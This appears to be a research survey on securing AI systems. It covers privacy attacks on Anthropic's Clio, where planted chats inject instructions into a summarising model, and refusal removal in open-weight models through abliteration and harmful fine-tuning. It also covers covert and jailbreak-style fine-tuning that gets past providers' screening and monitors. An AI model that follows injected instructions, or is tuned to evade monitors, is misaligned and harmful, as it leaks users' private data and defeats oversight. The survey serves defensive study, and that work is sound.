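Written summaries are harder to protect than counts, because a sentence can contain any detail from the conversations behind it. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues say in their paper *Clio* that formal guarantees like differential privacy are difficult to apply to such rich text, so they combined several imperfect protections.

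The first is redaction, in which a model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio then converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and clusters the answers whose numbers are close together. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model writes a title and short summary for each remaining cluster, again with instructions to omit anything private. Finally, another model audits each summary and scores it from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. Clio keeps summaries that score 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

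Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the redacted answers and none of the cluster summaries. The test therefore couldn't reveal any kind of leak that the auditor overlooks. They also checked the auditor on 1,237 examples and found it 98% accurate. They made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless summaries. This is a sensible check for accidental leaks but weaker evidence that the auditor would catch deliberate ones.

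Anthropic can also turn off two of the layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the audit. It does this when it uses Clio to investigate abuse, and it can then link the results to individual accounts, which it needs to do to ban abusers. It limits this access to a small number of authorised staff. Anthropic is both provider and deployer here. If it sold the same software to employers for analysing their own staff's chats, the protection would depend on whether the employers could change those settings.

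### The Cliopatra attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and attacked it. Their attacker is an outsider who can open accounts, add chats and read the published summaries, but can't choose the groups or change any settings. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions meant to make the summarising model reveal the target's diagnosis. The planted chats count towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster can pass with only one real person in it. Korolova had given a similar warning about fake accounts.

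For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked 100 synthetic medical chats, which they mixed with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without seeing the summaries.

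The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries revealed nothing. In a simpler version of the attack, which searched the summaries for disease names and succeeded 34% of the time, about half the successes were guesses. A version that did not guess answered for 17 of the 100 chats and was right every time. Those 17 are the more serious finding, because the attacker knows which answers to trust.

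Attackers who knew more symptoms succeeded more often. Their success rate came close to 100% when Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, but it levelled off with Meta's Llama models, possibly because redaction had already removed some of the diagnoses. Attacks succeeded less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got a certain answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. An attacker interested in one particular person would usually learn nothing from the largest dataset, but the 2% of patients exposed with certainty still don't get the protection they were promised.

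The most worrying result comes from a separate test of the auditor. The test used 163 clusters, across four families of models, from which the attacker could confidently read the target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that ages, genders and symptoms are common. Each detail is common by itself, but an attacker who already knows most of them needs only the last one. Using a stronger model as the auditor made no difference.

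#### What carries over to a deployer

Cliopatra's success rates are weak evidence of how often a deployer would succeed, because a deployer has different powers. A deployer may be able to lower the minimum or choose which conversations are included, and wouldn't need to trick the summarising model if they could rewrite its instructions.

The weakness in the minimum group size does carry over. A minimum of 50 protects someone only if the attacker doesn't control or already know about the other 49. An employer can create dummy accounts, and it may already have records on most people in a group. The auditor's blind spot carries over too, because a manager knows far more about an employee than the age, gender and symptom that Cliopatra's attacker started with.

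#### Anthropic's reply

In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted suggested when the attack first appeared that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, since Anthropic probably wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has published clusters from a pilot described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR wrote their own questions for the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and each study covered about 250,000 conversations.

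Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls an attack with planted chats possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, meet the minimums and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic answers that researchers don't run the queries themselves, and that its staff review each design and try it on public chats first.

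Random sampling is probably the strongest part of Anthropic's case. If a study includes one conversation in a hundred, an attacker has to plant about 5,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. A target who had only one relevant conversation also has a 99% chance of being left out of the study. A company that analyses every chat from its own 200 employees would have neither protection.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a team at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. It couldn't re-identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in response. The audit is good evidence about someone who only reads the published data, but the auditors received the clusters after sampling had ended, so they couldn't have tried planting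 chats.

Anthropic concedes that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by elimination. If 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation, or a small group.

### Tests with planted strings

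Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, reports a much more encouraging result for a similar product. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and put "canaries", such as fake email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples. Canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). After Mehta added a minimum cluster size of 25 and software that deletes text matching certain patterns, no canaries appeared in the summaries. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

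Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but judging by the counts, the deletion software was probably what prevented leaks from the 32 remaining clusters. All 32 still contained canaries, and only two of the canary-containing clusters hadn't leaked originally. If the clusters and summaries were otherwise the same, at least 30 would have leaked without the software. A larger group doesn't prevent a leak if the summary quotes one of its members.

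The deletion software's task was easy because Mehta had given it patterns for the kinds of secrets it had to find, namely email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and canary-like strings. Mehta acknowledges that software of this kind misses paraphrases and descriptions, such as a mention of the developer from a certain town who announced a start-up on a certain day.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, then chooses a form of leak that it doesn't catch. Cliopatra's attacker wanted the name of a disease, which matches no pattern for personal data. A stealthier version of the attack disguised the result as an ordinary request about a research topic. With Claude models, the share of successfully targeted summaries that mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the attacker's confident answers were still always right. A canary test can catch careless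 quotation, and a provider should fix anything it finds, but a score of zero means only that the strings in the test didn't leak.

### Summaries with a privacy guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, shows that conversations can be summarised with differential privacy. The system finds the centres of clusters of conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the cluster sizes before applying a minimum size. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details.

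The guarantee makes Urania's summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in them. At the weakest privacy setting, where the separate losses add up to an ε of 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics. At the strongest, with an ε of 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. But an ε of 17 allows one conversation to change the odds of a result by a factor of up to 24 million.

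A model acting as judge chose Urania's summaries over the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused. But both kinds scored poorly when the judge rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Even weak differential privacy settings can help against a real attack. Annamalai and colleagues tried Cliopatra on a version of Urania with an ε of 25. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes made Urania report a disease that nobody in the cluster had. With an ε of 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%, even though the system was still formally differentially private.

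Urania's guarantee also covers only single conversations, whereas LinkedIn's covers everything a member has done. Urania therefore gives weaker protection to people who mention the same illness in many chats.

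## Experiments on models whose weights can be changed

Cliopatra's attacker could not alter Clio, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can change the weights that make it refuse requests. Most experiments on such changes have tested refusals, because open-weight providers rely so heavily on refusals.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Since refusal training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place, an attacker only has to stop the model from declining.

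Dombrowski and colleagues measured this on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and also tried removing refusals without training. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The alterations hardly changed the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

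Refusals are also shallow in the more literal sense that they typically appear in the first few words of a reply, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. A little training that changes how replies begin can therefore change whether the model refuses. This probably helps explain why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service answers, for example, trains it on thousands of helpful openings and hardly any refusals.

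In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to land in one region and harmless ones in another, and the arrow between the two averages gives the direction. If researchers cancel the part of the activity that lies along this direction, the model mostly stops refusing. They can also make the change permanent by editing the weights. This form of refusal removal, called abliteration, needs no further training.

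Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a small Llama model and examined its internal signals. When the model answered a harmful request, these signals had moved towards those for harmless requests. But they also moved that way for several harmful requests that the model still refused, so something besides the refusal direction must affect whether it refuses.

Abliteration does less damage than fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model grade answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration barely changed them. The multiple-choice test didn't detect this loss, so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed the difference between the two methods.

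### Why removal matters more in capable models

To estimate the safety gap, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's accuracy on the knowledge test by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests after losing their refusals, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. With refusals intact, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A provider that tested only the intact models would have seen almost no increase in danger with size.

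Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. The score is only a proxy for risk, because it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on mostly harmless ones. A model may be less accurate on the dangerous questions, and the score would then overstate the risk. None of the models had defences designed to resist tampering.

Newer open-weight models can do far more, and some rarely refuse even before anyone changes their weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, evaluated a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. It was still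 well behind the strongest closed models. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run freely, whereas the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

### TamperBench

Studies of tampering are hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Other researchers had made five of them by hardening one Llama model against tampering.

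Two of the nine kinds simulate a deployer with no harmful intent, who fine-tunes on harmless data either by updating every weight or by training a small add-on, which takes less compute. Another two use the same methods with harmful data. A fifth trains on harmful data in other languages, and three more use techniques from jailbreaks. The last disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

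An attack that fails with one configuration may succeed with another, so Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or roughly 7,500 trials in all. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pair, they reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than 10%. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam.

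#### Why the cap matters

The 10% cap is relative to the original score, so a model that started at 59% on the exam had to stay above about 53%. Without the cap, the search could select badly damaged models. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when harmfulness was the only search criterion. The damaged model agreed to harmful requests and scored as dangerous, but its instructions would probably have been of little use. Without a cap, evaluators can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one and conclude that a defence failed when the attacker gained very little.

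The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two of the small Qwen models. An attacker with one narrow purpose might well accept the larger loss.

#### What the tests found

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One of the attacks that borrow from jailbreaks was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as harmful, averaging 0.81 to 0.82.

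Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of tampering, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds.

Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference to how well a model resisted. Qwen3 models that had their provider's full training usually ended up a little less harmful than the raw versions. The reverse was true for Llama 3, apparently because the fully trained models wrote better answers once they complied. Size didn't protect models either. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83.

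The judge rated how convincing an answer was, not whether the advice would work. Its scores also correlated only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with three other measures of harm, so the small differences between models mean little. It is much harder to attribute the fact that all 21 models gave way to measurement error.

### Defences built into the weights

The provider of an open-weight model can't supervise what people do with their copies, so any defence against tampering has to be built into the model before release.

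TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) uses adversarial meta-learning. During training, its developers repeatedly simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for a few steps and measuring how harmful it has become. After each simulated attack, they adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. After many rounds, further fine-tuning should not easily make the model harmful. In the version for weapons knowledge, the developers first train the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes hazardous text.

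Circuit breaking also trains the model to scramble its internal signals whenever it starts to represent a forbidden topic, which ruins the answer even if the model has already begun to comply. Some versions add latent adversarial training, in which the developers disturb these signals as an attacker might and train the model to behave safely anyway.

A self-destructing model is meant to become useless if someone fine-tunes it to be harmful. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most improves the model's answers to the training examples. A method called SEAM makes the direction that makes the model better at giving harmful answers roughly opposite to the one that makes it better at giving ordinary answers. Training the model to be harmful should therefore also make its ordinary answers worse, until it can't do much of anything.

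Of the four approaches, only filtering hazardous material out of the training text aims to leave nothing for an attacker to recover.

#### Resistance bought with ability

Hossain and colleagues found that TAR reduced the worst-case score of the Llama model by 0.12, more than the other published defences they tested. However, even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam, against roughly 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

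Testing only before and after an attack can hide such problems, and it can't distinguish a defence that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore tested 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. At each point t they calculated

resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under this curve. Multiplying the two stops a model from doing well merely by knowing nothing.

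TAR came last of the 11, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its safety score was high, at 0.917, but its capability score was 0.144. The safety score means that the model got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right, while guessing among four options would get 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may be the reason. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended model from the same family scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between those two could easily be due to chance.

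#### Better results against weak attacks

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still became harmful after tampering.

The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used little training and only 2% harmful examples. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against it, one Qwen model's harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. For one Llama model, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41, and the full-strength attack still pushed every tuned version to at least 0.82. A defence like this could be worthwhile for a provider that limits and screens what customers train on, but it offers little protection once the attacker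 has the weights and can choose the data.

### Durability claims that other teams overturned

Many of these defences looked much stronger when their own developers tested them. TAR's developers reported that it resisted 28 attacks, some lasting up to 5,000 training steps. RepNoise pushes a model's internal signals for harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers fine-tuned their model on up to 10,000 harmful examples and found that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions.

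Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the RepNoise test with the same model, code, data and scoring. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled randomly, and ran the attack five times. In two of the original configurations, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published results were within the range they saw, so the developers hadn't made them up or miscalculated. But the developers had reported only one run, and an attacker can repeat the attack as many times as they like.

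TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks with different random choices. They found that other minor changes to the fine-tuning software, the training configuration or the format of the test questions could matter just as much. Hazardous information that models had supposedly "unlearned" was often still easy to recover.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like those made for safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can be broken into, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is much less useful if it doesn't similarly specify the attacker's tools and time.

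The pattern goes beyond two defences. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In second-party tests, run by people who didn't build the defence, the best defences resist only around several hundred steps. Different units could explain part of this gap, because one step usually processes several examples. In batches of 32, 10,000 examples would take only about 310 steps. But TAR's developers stated their claim in steps, and it still didn't hold up.

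As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose provider had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

### Cheaper changes than fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM protect a model against attackers who try to train it to behave harmfully. Attackers don't need to do this if the model already contains enough knowledge. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against two changes that involve no training: refusal removal, and supplying the start of the model's reply for it to continue.

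SEAM did poorly against refusal removal. On one standard set of harmful requests, the defended Llama model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 2% before the attack and 73% after it. On another set, the share rose from 0% to 96%. TAR held up better. On the first set, the share rose from 5% to 26% with TAR, compared with 13% to 85% for the ordinary model. Supplying the opening had a modest effect on models of this size and a larger one on some smaller models.

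These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack got a harmful answer, which favors the attacker. A real attacker could still come close with far fewer variants. When Kuo and colleagues chose ten variants by first testing them on other requests, those ten achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar failures in three more models. One was a self-destructing Llama model, and another had learned safe behaviour during its original training rather than afterwards. Changing the models' instructions and internal signals, without retraining, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from all three.

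Kuo and colleagues simulated refusal removal during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning, and this lowered the success of the attacks by 10% to 20%. However, Qi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a defence trained on one version of an attack will stop other versions.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report the strongest positive result in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, to isolate the effect of the filtering.

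The filter first searches each document for terms associated with biological threats. The less strict version then uses a small model to select which documents with at least two of these terms to keep. The stricter version removes every such document, which amounted to about 8% of the main training text and included a lot of harmless biology. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

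The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that they had to complete without seeing answer options. These questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, which a public test can't contain.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant as earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

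#### How much is 10,000 steps?

The attack used 300 million tokens, about a twentieth of 1% of the 550 billion on which the researchers had trained each model. They acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of this length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The text may be harder to get. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and covers only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to restore the dangerous knowledge would have to find or write suitable material, and might need expert help. It is unknown how much this would slow an attacker.

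#### When the knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the main weakness of filtering, which is that a deployer can supply the missing material, for instance through a search tool. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did badly on them without help but well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

Adding circuit breaking solved this at first, and the models failed to answer even when the prompt contained the summary. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that supplied the knowledge filtering had removed, since fine-tuning can disable the circuit breaking.

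These questions were easy for anyone who had the right summary, so they tested reading more than expertise. Human experts search for information better than novices do, and a model without knowledge of biology may likewise be worse at finding sources and combining them into a plan. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien (2026), who co-led the study, now worries that the paper was too optimistic and considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models. The paper played down the danger of search tools on the grounds that a person could use them without the model's help. In autumn 2026 O'Brien called this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. O'Brien already knows how to program, for instance, but still gets a lot of help from agents that run experiments around the clock. By this reasoning, a model with no hazardous knowledge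 could greatly help an attacker by working through material the attacker already has.

#### Where filtering works

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. O'Brien reports that Anthropic reached similar conclusions with a different method. But Casper and colleagues note that one version of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Providers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell whether the problem there was filtering itself or only how it was done.

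The kind of restriction seems to matter a lot. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. A model can become rude without learning any facts. If this is right, a provider could use filtering to keep knowledge of certain pathogens out of a model, but not to stop a deployer from making it abusive.

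Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before a planned release of the weights, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and later training exercises. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than the company's previous model.

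O'Brien calls these results weak. The filtered biology models started at chance and had to learn nearly everything, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro starts at 81% and needs to recover less than ten points when someone fine-tunes it for hacking.

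## Experiments on custom training and settings of hosted models

Deployers who fine-tune a hosted model, unlike those who retrain downloaded weights, upload a file of example conversations, and the provider runs the training on its own servers.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists four checks that this arrangement allows. The provider can scan the uploaded examples and reject the file, mix in examples that reinforce refusals, test the finished model before the customer gets it, and filter the model's inputs and outputs afterwards. These checks add to a host's usual powers to monitor use, update safeguards and withdraw access.

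According to Microsoft's documentation from early 2025, the company rejects a training file if it finds harmful content above a certain severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft tells rejected customers which kinds of harm it found and doesn't charge them for the attempt, which is fair to honest customers but also gives attackers free feedback.

### Attacks on fine-tuning services

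Early attacks were cheap. In a policy brief, the research institute Stanford HAI (2024) reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's public service. Training on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards somewhat, as it does in open-weight models.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the provider's checks would stop a more careful attacker. OpenAI had given them early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning to look for weaknesses. They first taught the model a code using harmless examples, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. A reader who didn't know the code would have seen nothing obviously harmful in the training data. The model followed 99% of harmful requests in code and none in plain English, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test. It was less capable when working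 in code, but it still beat large open-source models of the time on a science exam.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needed no code. The harmful training examples also contained a jailbreak, so the model learned to comply whenever a prompt used the same kind of wording. To get past the providers' screening, the researchers hid these examples among a much larger number of harmless ones.

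| Service | Models tested | What the screening did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 | Let the mixed file through |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Flagged one set of harmless filler, but let another mixture through |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google had no screening there |

An automated judge scored each model's answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, as in TamperBench. The strongest version of the attack scored 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on nearly every model. Several well-known jailbreaks used without training all scored below 0.6. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked did about as well on a general knowledge test as before training.

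The screening still helped, because it forced the attackers to dilute their data. On Google's unscreened service, Murphy and colleagues could also train on harmful examples alone. This made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the diluted mixture did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted mixture had already produced most of the increase in harmfulness.

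The judge again couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. Nearly all the tests used the same set of questions and answers, and none involved agents. GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, dates from April 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that customers can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will help with anything. This seems slightly too strong for a hosted model, since the provider can still filter the fine-tuned model's answers or shut it down. In these experiments, however, the harmful answers did reach the researchers.

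### Why checking examples one at a time cannot suffice

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no screen a provider builds can be good enough if it judges each example separately. Their attack resembles two students cheating in an exam by agreeing that a cough means A and a dropped pencil means B. An invigilator who considers each cough and each dropped pencil separately has no reason to object to any of them.

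The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that providers allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, which they have good reason to do, since a forum moderator may want a model to classify a threatening post. The second is that a model has several ordinary ways of replying to the same request. An attacker can then train the model to choose its reply according to the answer to a forbidden multiple-choice question in the request. Every training example is a harmless request with a reply that the original model might well have given, so even a filter that never made a mistake would pass it. The filter would pass later conversations with the trained model for the same reason.

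Davies and colleagues tried two versions of this attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Each version answered 60 of 61 new questions about explosives correctly. The researchers then added two monitors, one to detect breaches of OpenAI's rules and one to flag anything suspicious. The two attacks still got 97% and 82% of the answers past both monitors. The same monitors cut Halawi and colleagues' two coded attacks to 16% and 34%, so codes had become much easier to spot since 2024.

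The attack proves that a hidden channel exists, but each choice among four replies conveys only the letter of one multiple-choice answer. Davies and colleagues describe how a model could spell out a longer answer one character at a time, but they didn't test this. A page of 2,000 characters would take 2,000 requests, which a provider could notice in its logs. Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that other attacks are more practical.

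A provider could instead look for patterns across many examples, such as a link between the wording of the replies and the correct answers. Davies and colleagues made this harder by giving each answer up to nine different wordings, and a small OpenAI model learned these with little loss of accuracy. They didn't test the attack against a monitor that compares examples, so it is unclear how well one would detect it.

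### Auditing the finished model

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent examine the whole training job. The agent could read the training file, question both the original and the trained model, and run a standard set of harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the file. For example, if the file taught the model a code, the agent could learn the code and ask a harmful question in it. The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

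The researchers tested the agent on eight published attacks, including the two coded ones, and on five harmless training jobs, auditing each job 20 times. With the cut-off set to give false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless jobs, the agent caught the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs. It caught each of the eight attacks in at least one audit.

The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless jobs. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the same agent flagged only 6.2% of audits of malicious jobs. When a second agent reviewed ten audits before deciding, the detection rate rose to 49.4%, with no false alarms. Some harmless jobs also reasonably received high scores, because the training had weakened the model's refusals.

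Even if the agent's false-positive rate were really 1%, a large service would need people to review the jobs it flagged. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest jobs. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still frequently get past the agent, and their eight attacks didn't include the one that Davies and colleagues designed to look harmless.

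A provider also holds the weights, so it can examine the model's internal signals as well as its answers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes small classifiers that use these signals to recognise coded attacks. *CANARY* (2026) looks for traces of harmful training in the signals before its effects appear in the model's answers.

Customers already complain about the simpler checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said that OpenAI had rejected a clean training file as unsafe. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another reported that a file that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed OpenAI's safety tests, even with the same options. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. These are anecdotes, but a provider that tightens its screening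 can expect more such complaints.

### Which models customers can still train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs either. OpenAI gives no reason in its notice.

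The models that customers could fine-tune were already well behind OpenAI's best. In June 2026, customers could train GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on examples. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for its better answers, was available only for o4-mini. Neither method was available for any GPT-6 model.

Customers can keep using models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and anyone who has removed the safeguards from a version of either model will lose access to that version then.

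OpenAI's timetable applies only to its own platform. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run separate fine-tuning services, and the attacks are relevant to any that lets customers train a capable model.

### Settings and ranked instructions

Many deployers never train a model, but write standing instructions for it, usually called a system prompt, and choose from the provider's options. Providers commonly train their models to rank instructions in what researchers call an instruction hierarchy, with the provider's rules first, then the deployer's system prompt, then the end user's messages. For example, customers shouldn't be able to override a bank's instruction that its chatbot discuss only banking, and the bank shouldn't be able to override the provider's ban on helping with weapons.

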